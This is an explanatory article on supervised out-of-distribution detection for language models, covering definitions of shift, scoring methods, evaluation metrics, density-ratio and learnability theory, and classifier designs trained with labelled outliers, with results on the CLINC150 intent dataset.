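# Supervised out-of-distribution detection for language models

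## What out-of-distribution detection is and what makes it supervised

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Suppose a company trains a language model to summarise BBC news articles, and a user pastes in a cooking recipe (an example close to one in *AP-OOD* by Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026). The model has no built-in way to decline, so it will write something in the form of a news summary, which may be nonsense. A much smaller mismatch can also cause failures. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a summariser on BBC articles and gave it CNN articles, and it often produced "All images are copyrighted" (*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*). An OOD detector runs alongside such a model and flags suspect inputs, so that the system can refuse,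 ask the user, or hand the case to a person.

The same problem arises for assistants with a fixed set of tasks. For *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) collected queries for 150 "intents", the things a user may want done, such as moving money between accounts. They also collected queries that fit none of these, such as "how are my sports teams doing". A classifier with 150 possible answers will pick one even when none fits. If it treats the sports query as a supported one, the user gets a completely wrong reply. If it rejects a supported query, the user sees a fallback message and tries again. Larson and colleagues therefore worried more about missed outliers than about false alarms. An operator with thousands of flags to review may not share that preference.

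### What counts as a shift

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same source as the normal training inputs of the model or its detector. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a source that differs in topic, style, task or category. An outlier is any OOD example, in training or testing. Anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition are closely related to OOD detection. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) puts them all in one framework because each looks for departures from some notion of normal data.

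Hofmann and colleagues give a more mathematical definition, in which an input x is OOD if p(x), the probability density of ID inputs, falls below some small number ε. This can differ from the definition by source. If the ID data is BBC articles, one about an obscure sport may have a very low p(x) but still be ID by source. Text from a different source can also closely resemble the ID data. In a translation experiment, Ren and colleagues counted legal text as OOD because it came from another dataset, but it shared more of its single words with the training data (48.8%) than any other test set did, and none of their scores could distinguish it from ID text. Benchmarks use the definition by source because experimenters know where a text came from but don't know p(x).

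*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text into semantic features, which depend on the correct label, and background features, which do not. Under background shift, the style, source or domain changes while the categories and correct labels stay the same. For example, film reviews and book reviews use much the same words of praise ("best", "beautifully"), but "movie" becomes "book". Semantic shift introduces categories or tasks absent from the ID data, as when a flight-booking system gets a request for meal vouchers.

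Background shift is often called covariate shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs x that leaves P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, unchanged, and semantic shift as any change in P(y | x). For detectors, the useful definition of semantic shift is the narrower one in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng et al., 2023), which limits the term to new categories. The ID data have K classes, and everything novel goes into class K+1.

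Flagging background shift may not be useful, since a model can do just as well on the shifted inputs. Arora and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on film reviews, and it was 94.4% accurate on Yelp reviews of businesses, compared with 93.8% on film reviews. A detector that flagged every Yelp review would be correct by definition, but its flags would be a nuisance. In other cases the shift does hurt the model. When they took a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another and moved it between two datasets for that task, its accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%. Benchmarks of OOD detection usually measure how well a detector identifies OOD inputs, which are not necessarily the inputs the model gets wrong.

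Near OOD inputs closely resemble the ID data, and far OOD inputs clearly differ from it. For the BBC summariser, Ren and colleagues treat articles from other news publishers as near, and online forums and chat dialogues as far. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) instead defines near OOD as a semantic shift alone, which it produces by splitting one dataset by class, and far OOD as a semantic shift combined with a change of domain. A CNN article given to a BBC summariser is near OOD under the first definition but fits neither category under the second, so readers need to know how a test set was built before they can interpret a claim of good "near-OOD" performance.

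### Scores and thresholds

A detector gives each input an OOD score s(x) and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Here a higher score means the input is more likely to be OOD, though many papers reverse the sign. Hofmann and colleagues use a common method that requires no outliers, setting the threshold so that 95% of a fresh set of ID inputs pass.

The simplest score comes for free with any classifier. For n classes the classifier computes raw values a₁ to aₙ and converts them to probabilities with the softmax function:

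p(k | x) = exp(aₖ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ))

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability. The OOD score is its negative:

s(x) = −max over k of p(k | x)

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that outliers tend to get a lower maximum softmax probability than in-distribution (ID) inputs. But an outlier can still get a high one, because the exponential in softmax grows so fast that it turns a modest lead in the raw values into near-certainty. When they fed random noise to an image classifier for handwritten digits, its confidence in the digit it chose was 91%.

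A second weakness is specific to background shift. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label given a text is proportional to the product of how common the label is, how likely the semantic features are under that label, and how likely the background features are under it. The last term is by definition the same for every label, so it cancels. As Arora and colleagues point out, an ideal classifier's confidence therefore carries no information about the background.

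The other standard score uses embeddings. A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) internally as a vector of numbers, its embedding. To get one vector for a whole text of t tokens, Ren and colleagues average the vectors h₁ to hₜ from the last layer of the part of the model that reads the input:

z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₜ) / t

They compute z for many ID texts and fit a Gaussian, a multidimensional bell curve, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. A new text gets as its score the squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean:

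s(x) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Without Σ⁻¹, this would be the ordinary squared distance. The matrix gives more weight to differences in directions where ID texts hardly vary. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the score for image classifiers. That version has a separate mean for each class and one shared covariance, and the score is the distance to the nearest class mean. A summariser has no classes, so its version uses a single Gaussian.

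Averaging a text's token vectors can hide the difference between ID texts and outliers. Hofmann and colleagues construct a toy case in which every ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every outlier has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). No outlier token is near an ID token, but the averages for both groups are near (0, 0), so the Mahalanobis distance of the average cannot separate them.

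### The meanings of "supervised"

Both of these scores belong to ID-only detectors, which are fitted without outliers. Researchers disagree on whether to call such detectors "supervised". Zhang and colleagues call a method supervised if its ID examples carry class labels, so maximum softmax probability counts as supervised even though it uses no outliers. They clarify in a footnote that the word does not refer to OOD data. Hofmann and colleagues instead call their method supervised when it trains with outliers and unsupervised otherwise. The survey by Lang and colleagues avoids this ambiguity by classifying methods first by whether OOD data are available and then, if they are not, by whether ID labels are.

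From here on, we call a method "supervised" if it trains on outliers, whether or not it also uses class labels for the in-distribution (ID) data. There are two main kinds of outliers.

Labelled outliers are examples that someone has identified and marked as OOD. Larson and colleagues' out-of-scope queries are a good example, and they show why such data are scarce. An annotator has to know all 150 intents to be sure that a query fits none of them. Only about 69% of the queries that crowd workers wrote for prompts aimed outside the supported range actually fell outside it. The final dataset has 1,200 out-of-scope queries and 22,500 in-scope ones, and only 100 of the out-of-scope queries were for training.

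Auxiliary outliers are text from a separate, broad corpus that stands in for the unknown OOD inputs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used Wikipedia sentences as auxiliary outliers for their text classifiers and kept them disjoint from the test outliers. Hofmann and colleagues name C4, a large collection of web text, as the usual choice. Using auxiliary outliers is far cheaper than annotation but less precise, because a web crawl contains news articles, so some of the "outliers" for a news summariser will effectively be ID. A broad corpus is also not always available; Hofmann and colleagues give the example of translation from a less widely spoken language.

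Researchers also make artificial OOD examples, called pseudo-outliers, by altering, mixing or generating text or its embeddings. A trained detector, unlike an ID-only one, is fitted to both ID examples and outliers of any of these kinds.

Training on outliers means the designer no longer has to guess what a shift looks like. An ID-only score depends on such a guess, and maximum softmax probability, as shown above, assumes semantic shift. A trained detector can learn the difference from examples; in the ideal case it estimates the ratio of the outliers' density to the ID density. But it may learn only what separates ID data from those particular outliers. Arora and colleagues trained a logistic regression on word counts, using 80% of the ID and OOD test data, and scored it on the remaining 20%. It was almost perfect on pairs of sentiment datasets. They called it an "oracle" and treated its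 performance as an estimate of the best achievable result, because a deployed detector can seldom train on the same source its outliers will come from.

### In-distribution for a general language model

All of this assumes that we can identify the ID data. This is easy for a fine-tuned model, one that developers have trained further on a narrower dataset, because the ID data are the fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues asked MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, whether there are nuclear power plants in the United States. The model calculated 60% of 50 states and answered 30. The original Llama 2's training data almost certainly included text about nuclear power, so the question is OOD only relative to the fine-tuning data.

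A general-purpose model has no such narrow dataset. Its developers train it first on an enormous range of text, then on human-written answers, synthetic data and reinforcement learning tasks. It is not obvious which phase should define what counts as normal, since a style of question may be abundant in the first phase and absent from the later ones. Outsiders also mostly cannot check what the training data contained. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models, and the average was 40 points out of 100. Training data was among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. So a researcher who assembles a set of "OOD" texts for such a model usually cannot show that the model never trained on them.

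People have found ways around this, each with a drawback. One is to train a small model on a known corpus. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories generated by GPT-4, and then put typing errors into the inputs. The corpus should contain almost no typos, so these inputs are almost certainly OOD, but nobody would deploy this model. Another way is to use events and tasks that postdate the training data, which Lang and colleagues note are new to the model.

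The most practical approach is to define ID without reference to the model's training data. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, write that the boundary between ID and OOD "became blurry" for models trained on web-scale text, and they define ID by the scope of an agent, meaning the requests its operator wants it to handle. The ID set is then whatever examples the operator collects. If a user asks a banking assistant for a sonnet, the request is OOD even if the underlying model writes excellent sonnets. Most work on trained detectors for large models has to adopt some version of this definition. A flag from such a detector marks a request as unlike the operator's examples but doesn't show whether the model would have handled it well.

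### AUROC, FPR95 and the base rate

Papers mostly report results using two metrics. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, and as Hendrycks and Gimpel observe, it stays the same if you swap which class counts as positive and reverse the scores.

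FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positive class, but papers differ on which class is positive. Hendrycks and colleagues take OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. Arora and colleagues report the same quantity as a "false alarm rate". *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) instead takes ID as positive, which makes FPR95 the share of OOD inputs the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lee and colleagues and Hofmann and colleagues also take ID as positive, as do other recent papers such as *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026).

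The two versions of FPR95 can differ widely for the same detector. Suppose ID scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores, which vary more, are normally distributed with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 2. AUROC is 0.87 whichever class is positive, but FPR95 is 33% with ID as the positive class and 79% with OOD as the positive class. Comparing FPR95 across papers therefore requires checking which definition each paper uses.

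AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common outliers are, though this is often what matters most to an operator. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs and misses 20% of outliers will flag 495 ID inputs and 80 outliers. Those error rates would look respectable in most results tables, but only 80 of the 575 flags, or 14%, are correct.

Test sets tend to contain a higher proportion of outliers, so more of a detector's flags are correct. Hendrycks and colleagues used one outlier for every five ID inputs, and at that ratio the same detector would be right in 76% of its flags (80 out of 105). Some papers therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which depends on the proportion of outliers, but only the proportion in the test set. For half of the flags to be right in the stream of 10,000, with 80 outliers still caught, the detector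 could raise at most 80 false alarms on the 9,900 ID inputs. That is a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, about a sixth of the 5% that the customary 95% threshold allows.

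## What a detector learns from labelled outliers

The simplest trained detector is a binary classifier. Its designer labels ID texts 0 and outliers 1, and the classifier outputs g(x), an estimate of the probability that x is an outlier. With enough data, g(x) approaches a value given by an exact formula, which explains why training on outliers can work very well and why it can fail completely on new kinds of outliers.

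### The density ratio

As before, p(x) is the density of ID inputs. Let q(x) be the density of the training outliers and π their share of the training set. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is −log g(x) on an outlier and −log(1 − g(x)) on an ID input. With more and more data, its average tends to

L = ∫ [−π q(x) log g(x) − (1 − π) p(x) log(1 − g(x))] dx

A sufficiently flexible classifier can choose g(x) separately for every x, so it can minimise the bracket one point at a time. The derivative with respect to g(x) is zero when

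π q(x) / g(x) = (1 − π) p(x) / (1 − g(x))

which rearranges to

log [g(x) / (1 − g(x))] = log [q(x) / p(x)] + log [π / (1 − π)]

The left-hand side is the log odds, the raw value that the classifier computes before turning it into a probability. The right-hand side is the log density ratio plus a constant that doesn't depend on x. The log density ratio is positive where x is more common among the training outliers than in the ID data. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the same optimum and warn that it is asymptotic. A real classifier may approach it extremely slowly, and its architecture has its own biases.

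The formula doesn't refer to OOD inputs in general, so if all the training outliers are legal documents, the ideal detector detects legal documents. If neither sample could contain an input x, then p(x) and q(x) are both zero and their ratio is undefined, so the classifier's output on x is pure extrapolation.

When the outliers at deployment come from q, a threshold on the density ratio catches at least as many of them as any other detector with the same false-alarm rate. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

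The constant matters when outliers are more or less common in use than in training. If their share in use is π′, the correct log odds differ from the trained ones by

log [π′ / (1 − π′)] − log [π / (1 − π)]

Changing the proportion of outliers shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that AUROC and FPR95 therefore don't change either. A threshold that flags 5% of ID inputs still flags 5% of them. But the probabilities can be badly wrong. Suppose half of the training examples were outliers and the classifier gives an input a probability of 0.9. If only 1% of inputs in use are outliers, the correct probability is about 8%. An operator who wants to flag only inputs that are more likely OOD than not should then set the threshold at 0.99 instead of 0.5. This correction assumes that only the proportion of outliers has changed. If the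 kind of outlier has changed, q(x) itself is wrong, and shifting the scores by a constant won't correct it.

### Narrow and broad outliers in one dimension

Suppose each input is a single number and the ID data follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The training outliers follow N(2,1). The log density ratio is then

log [q(x) / p(x)] = −(x − 2)²/2 + x²/2 = 2x − 2

The score rises with x, so the detector flags every x above a threshold. A 5% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at x = 1.645, and the detector catches 64% of outliers from N(2,1). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this is the most any detector could catch at that false-alarm rate.

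If the outliers in use come from N(−4,1), the detector catches only about eight in a billion, even though they are twice as far from the ID mean as those from N(2,1) and easy to spot on a plot. Its score is −10 at x = −4 and −2 at the centre of the ID data, so it rates these outliers as more normal than a typical ID input. Its AUROC is 0.92 on N(2,1) but 0.002 on N(−4,1), which is far worse than guessing.

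Training on broad outliers from N(0,25), which have a standard deviation of 5, gives a different score:

log [q(x) / p(x)] = 0.48x² − log 5

This score rises in both directions from zero. A 5% false-alarm rate now puts the thresholds at ±1.96, and the detector catches about 52% of outliers from N(2,1) and 98% of those from N(−4,1). Broader training data therefore lower detection by 12 percentage points on the outliers that the narrow detector was built for, but raise detection of the others from almost none to almost all. Narrow training data are the right choice for an operator who knows exactly which outliers will arrive. Most operators don't know this, so for them the broader coverage is worth the 12-point loss.

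Training outliers can also combine known outliers with broad artificial ones. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical version of the same failure, in which the known outliers are patients with high blood pressure. Very low blood pressure is rare among healthy patients but even rarer among the known outliers, so a detector that uses the ratio of the two densities classes a patient who has it as normal. The paper's solution is to add artificial outliers drawn uniformly from the whole input space. This keeps the outlier density q(x) above a fixed positive level everywhere, so any input that is rare enough in the ID data gets a high score. In the one-dimensional example, drawing half of the training outliers from N(2,1) and half from N(0,25) gives cuts at about −2.58 and 1.70. The detector then catches 62% of outliers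 from N(2,1), two points fewer than if it were trained on N(2,1) alone, and 92% of those from N(−4,1), which is most of the benefit of using broad outliers.

Lau and colleagues also saw the failure in real data. They trained a classifier on network traffic records, with one type of attack as its known outliers, and tested it on denial-of-service attacks. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.345, below the 0.431 of random guessing. Adding artificial outliers raised the area to 0.793. Across five datasets, one of them harmful text represented by sentence embeddings, adding artificial outliers helped on 19 of the 24 outlier categories absent from training.

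They prove, too, that such a classifier's error converges to the lowest possible error, provided that the optimal function is smooth. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the excess error shrinks at the rate

n^(−α(q₀ + 1) / (d + α(q₀ + 2)))

where n is the size of the smallest of the three samples (ID data, known outliers and artificial outliers), d is the number of dimensions, α measures smoothness, and q₀ measures how rarely inputs fall near the decision boundary. With α = q₀ = 1 and the 384-dimensional embeddings of their text experiment, halving the excess error at this rate would take about 10⁵⁸ times as much data. This is a worst-case rate, and real embeddings probably fill only a small part of the space, but the theorem can't explain why the method works on text.

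Broader outliers also help only up to a point. The detector trained on N(0,25) ranks inputs by their distance from zero, as the ID density p(x) does. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove more generally that the ideal classifier between ID data and uniform noise gives the same ranking as p(x), so a detector trained on uniform outliers is equivalent to a density score that uses only ID data. They argue that this is why density scores do poorly on images, since learning to tell photographs from noise teaches a model little about other photographs. The same argument should hold for text, because a random vector doesn't resemble any sentence's embedding. Useful outliers need to cover the range of inputs the detector might receive, which is why outlier exposure uses large general corpora.

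### When no learner can succeed

No outlier sample is broad enough to cover every shift. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove this for any detector that gives the same score to many different inputs. One can construct outliers that differ from ID data but have the same distribution of scores, so the detector flags them only at its false-alarm rate. For the broad detector above, deleting the minus signs from ID data produces such outliers. A source of only positive numbers is clearly not N(0,1), but the detector flags 5% of its outputs, the same as for ID data.

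So a guarantee has to restrict which shifts can occur. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, work out which restrictions are enough. Their learner gets n ID examples with class labels and no outliers. It must produce a classifier that sorts ID inputs into K classes and puts outliers into class K+1. A "domain" combines an ID distribution, an outlier distribution and a share of outliers. OOD detection is learnable over a family of domains if there is an algorithm A such that, for every domain in the family,

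E[R(A(S))] − R* ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

Here S is the training sample, R is the expected loss on the mixture of ID inputs and outliers, and R* is the lowest value of R over H, the class of classifiers A can choose from. The same bound ε(n) must hold for the whole family.

These theorems apply to trained detectors even though the learner in them sees no outliers. A can be any procedure that turns ID examples into a classifier, including one that trains against a fixed web crawl. If no algorithm works for a family of domains, then one that uses a fixed web crawl doesn't either. Labelled outliers help avoid this limit only to the extent that they carry information about the outliers the detector will encounter.

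The most general result is that OOD detection is not learnable over the family of all domains, for any H whose classifiers don't all make the same ID-or-OOD decisions. One reason is overlap between ID data and outliers. The best classifier accepts inputs in the overlap when outliers are rare and rejects them when outliers are common, so a learner that doesn't know the share of outliers has to choose a rule that will be wrong in one of the two cases. Fang and colleagues prove that learning fails under two conditions. The family must contain a domain with overlap and the same domain at every other share of outliers, and H must be able to get the loss arbitrarily close to zero on the ID data alone and on the outliers alone. Overlap is normal when benchmarks define OOD by source, because many CNN articles could just as well have appeared on the BBC.

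Ruling out overlap doesn't solve the problem. Over the family of all domains without overlap, learning still fails under these conditions:

- H has finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a largest number of inputs that its classifiers can divide between ID and OOD in every possible way.
- For each input, some classifier in H rejects it.
- There is no upper limit on how many inputs a classifier in H can accept.

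Standard neural networks on continuous inputs generally meet all of these conditions. A finite VC dimension makes ordinary classification learnable, so this result shows how much harder the task becomes without examples from one class.

Several restrictions make learning possible again. For fully connected networks, and for softmax scores built on them, a large enough network can learn the family of domains without overlap if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. This result also requires that the loss never penalise confusing two ID classes more than rejecting an ID input. Texts of limited length over a fixed vocabulary form a finite set, but the obvious learner, which accepts only texts it has already seen, could need about as many examples as there are possible texts.

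A more realistic restriction is that the family contains only finitely many ID distributions. If the input space is also bounded, OOD detection is learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, H contains one classifier that is nearly optimal on both the ID data and every outlier distribution that the family pairs with that ID distribution. Fang and colleagues call this condition compatibility. It fails when two possible outlier distributions require different classifiers, as N(2,1) and N(−4,1) do when the false-alarm budget is fixed.

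Detection is easier to learn for far OOD data. Learning is possible if every outlier lies more than some distance τ from all possible ID inputs, the input space is closed and bounded, and the K ID classes are learnable.

Overlap is also a problem for AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on the share of outliers. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that AUROC is not learnable over all domains if the candidate scores include two that order some pair of inputs differently. In the Gaussian example, the best ranking against N(2,1) increases with x and has an AUROC of 0.92, while the best ranking against N(−4,1) decreases with x and has an AUROC of 0.998. No single ranking achieves both, and a learner trained only on N(0,1) has to pick one.

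Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed vary between domains. Even under this definition, the absence of overlap doesn't guarantee learnability when H is unrestricted. If a share α of inputs are outliers, no learner can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α) for every domain without overlap. With 10% outliers, this bound is 9%, while accepting every input gives an error rate of 10%.

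Garov and Chaudhuri's positive results depend on some knowledge of the geometry. If the gap τ between ID data and outliers is known, the learner can accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. This never accepts an outlier, and it accepts more of the ID data as the sample grows. Even without a gap, a known limit on how sharply the ID density or the outlier density can change is enough, provided the two don't overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties like these. That is plausible, but nobody deploying a text detector knows τ, and in hundreds of dimensions, covering the ID region can take an enormous number of examples.

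### Different training methods, same ratio

Many methods train on outliers without fitting a separate binary classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what each would converge to with unlimited data, and found that the density ratio appears in every case. In the table below, 1 − g(x) is the ideal binary classifier's probability that x is ID, and c(x) is the highest probability that an ideal classifier for the K ID classes gives to any class. A higher score means x is more likely to be ID. The last column gives the percentage of outliers that image classifiers accept when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, averaged over five training set-ups.

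| Training method | Ideal score | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier sharing a network with the ID classifier | 1 − g(x) | 18.9% |
| Extra class for outliers, scored by that class's probability | 1 − g(x) | 19.3% |
| Extra class for outliers, scored by the most likely ID class | (1 − g(x)) c(x) | 19.6% |
| Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be unsure on outliers | (1 − g(x)) (c(x) − 1/K) + 1/K | 19.5% |

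An ordinary classifier trained without outliers accepted 60.8%. The differences between the methods are negligible compared with that gap. Another method trains a classifier's "energy", a score computed from all its raw outputs, to be low on ID data and high on outliers. Its ideal ranking is the same as that of 1 − g(x).

The outlier exposure score can fail to separate ID inputs from outliers when some ID inputs fit every class equally well. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that predicts which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so c(x) is 1/K for a photo of that side, and the outlier exposure score is also 1/K. A poker chip used as a training outlier gets the same score. The binary classifier separates the two easily, and so does the product (1 − g(x)) c(x), which is close to 1/K for the coin and close to 0 for the chip.

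The ID classifier's confidence, c(x), can help with outliers unlike those used in training, because it doesn't depend directly on which outliers were chosen. In one set-up, the ID data were CIFAR-10, small photos of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and the training outliers came from OpenImages, a broad collection of photos. The binary classifier accepted only 0.04% of new OpenImages photos as ID, but it accepted 77.5% of photos from CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 with different categories. The ordinary classifier, which hadn't trained on any outliers, accepted fewer of the CIFAR-100 photos, 60.4%. Multiplying the binary classifier's probability by the ID classifier's confidence reduced the share accepted to 58.8%.

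## Classifiers with an explicit out-of-distribution label

Most ways of training on outliers estimate the same density ratio given unlimited data, but the choice of design can matter a lot when there are only a few hundred labelled outliers. The most direct designs give OOD inputs their own label and train an ordinary classifier to predict it. They differ mainly in where they place the classifier and how much it shares with the task model.

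### A separate ID-or-OOD classifier

One option is to put the binary classifier described above in front of the task model. The classifier is trained with cross-entropy, and its OOD score is g(x), the estimated probability that an input is an outlier. Only inputs that score below the threshold reach the task model. The ID texts need no class labels, so this works for summarisers and chat assistants as well as for classifiers, and the task model does not need retraining. However, the operator must train a second model and run it on every input, and that model does not use class labels even when the operator has them.

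*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) describes a classifier for chat assistants that takes both a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, such as to answer questions about healthcare policy) and a user prompt as input. Each training pair is labeled on-topic or off-topic. GPT-4o generated more than two million pairs, of which the experiments mainly used about 17,000. Because the system prompt defines the allowed topics, one classifier can in principle serve many applications. But the off-topic examples are pseudo-outliers written by GPT-4o, and they may differ from the off-topic requests that real users type.

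### An extra class in the task classifier

If the task model is itself a classifier with K classes, it can have one more, class K + 1, for outliers. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy over K + 1 classes:

L = −(average over ID texts of log p(y | x)) − (average over outliers of log p(K+1 | x))

where y is the correct class of an ID text. The OOD score is p(K+1 | x). A system can also do without a threshold and reject an input whenever K + 1 is the most likely class. This is the cheapest design to run. If the last layer reads a vector of d numbers, the extra class adds d weights and a bias, and the classifier still needs only one pass per input.

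A theoretical objection to adding an out-of-distribution class is that nothing guarantees unfamiliar inputs will get a high logit for it. The logit for this class, K + 1, is w·h + b, where h is the final hidden vector and w and b are the class's weights and bias. An outlier gets a high logit only if its h points roughly in the direction of w. Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this objection in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* and reply that the design works well in practice.

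Their text experiments only partly support them. They trained small recurrent networks with text from WikiText-2, a Wikipedia corpus, as auxiliary outliers, and compared the extra class with outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on outliers. With 20 Newsgroups (posts sorted by topic) as the ID data, the extra class had fewer false alarms than outlier exposure on all five test sources. For example, at the threshold that catches 95% of IMDB film reviews, it wrongly flagged 1.8% of ID posts, against 18.6% for outlier exposure. With SST (sentences from film reviews, sorted by sentiment) as the ID data, the extra class wrongly flagged 0.7% of ID sentences when the outliers were IMDB reviews, but 70.9% when they were image captions, against 33.0% for outlier exposure on the captions.

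This is strange, because IMDB reviews are about films, like the ID data, and image captions are not. Length may explain it, since SST texts and captions are single sentences and IMDB reviews have many. In both experiments with short ID texts (SST and the question dataset TREC), the extra class detected IMDB and Yelp reviews almost perfectly but did worse on all three sources of single sentences. Thulasidasan and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the classifier had partly learned to use length as a shortcut, and its excellent IMDB score is weak evidence of how well it recognises unfamiliar content.

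### A joint model with two heads

A joint model has one shared network and two output layers, or heads, one for the task and one for the ID-or-OOD decision. Kim and Kim (2018), in *Joint Learning of Domain Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection with Dynamic Class Weighting*, built one for Amazon's Alexa. A recurrent network turns each spoken request into a vector of 200 numbers. The first head assigns it to a domain such as weather, or to an OOD class. The second head only decides between ID and OOD. With L_D and L_O as the cross-entropy losses of the two heads, the loss on one request is

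L_J = L_D + α L_O

and the total is

L = (2 − λ) × (sum of L_J over ID requests) + λ × (sum of L_J over outliers)

Kim and Kim wanted the highest accuracy possible while accepting no more than a fixed share of outliers, so they adjusted λ during training, starting from 1. After each pass through the data, they measured the share of outliers accepted on a separate development set, then raised λ if the share was above the limit and lowered it otherwise. The step was initially 0.1, and they halved it each time the share went from above the limit to within it.

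The training data contained 712,000 ID requests and 255,000 outliers for a task with 21 domains. When the system could accept at most 5% of outliers, separate models for the two jobs reached 83.7% accuracy and the best joint model reached 90.4%. Most of that gain came from using a single classifier with an extra class, which reached 88.3% with the second head switched off by setting α to zero. The second head raised this to 88.4%, and adjusting λ added the last two points. A harder task with 1,500 Alexa skills gave the same ordering at a limit of 1%: 72.4% for separate models, 74.1% for the extra class alone, 74.3% with the second head, and 77.3% with λ adjusted as well.

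In the ideal case, changing λ would have the same effect as moving the threshold, so the gain from λ suggests that the networks were some way from the ideal. The gain may also reflect Kim and Kim's decision to threshold the highest class confidence rather than the probability of OOD.

One practical advantage of a second head over an extra class is that it can train on ID texts without class labels, as Bitterwolf and colleagues point out. In an image experiment where only 10% of the ID examples had labels, their joint model did better than outlier exposure. The joint model's OOD score can be the second head's probability alone or that probability combined with the first head's confidence.

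### The three designs on CLINC150

In 2019, when the language model BERT was new, Larson and colleagues tested an extra class, a separate classifier and a confidence threshold on the same intent queries. Researchers still use the dataset, now called CLINC150, so the original results are a useful starting point, though they are no longer state of the art.

Some of the out-of-scope queries were crowd workers' mistakes, written for one of the 150 intents but fitting none of them. The rest came from prompts about topics found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. Each prompt contributed at most four queries, all placed in the same part of the data, so the training and test outliers don't share prompts. Crowd workers wrote the in-scope queries in the same way, so style does little to distinguish the two groups. The out-of-scope queries are near outliers, in the sense used earlier. For example, "create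 a contact labeled mom" is out of scope, while "Send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" is in scope.

The full training set has 15,000 in-scope queries and 100 out-of-scope ones. Larson and colleagues also made a version with half the in-scope queries, one with 25 to 100 queries per intent, and one with 250 out-of-scope queries. The table gives their results for BERT. In-scope accuracy covers the 150 intents, and out-of-scope recall is the share of the 1,000 out-of-scope test queries that the system rejected.

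| Design | Out-of-scope training queries | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class, half the in-scope queries | 100 | 96.4% | 40.9% |
| Extra class | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Confidence threshold | none | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Separate classifier, 1,000 in-scope queries | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Separate classifier, with 14,750 Wikipedia sentences as extra outliers | 250 | 96.0% | 40.4% |

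The main finding, shown in the last two columns, is that a classifier could label 97% of supported queries correctly and still accept more than half of the unsupported ones. The best out-of-scope recall in any of the experiments was only 66.0%, from the assistant-building toolkit Rasa with 250 out-of-scope training queries.

BERT trained with 100 labelled outliers did worse than BERT with a confidence threshold and no training outliers, but with 250 it did better. The comparison slightly favours the threshold, because Larson and colleagues chose it using validation data that included another 100 out-of-scope queries.

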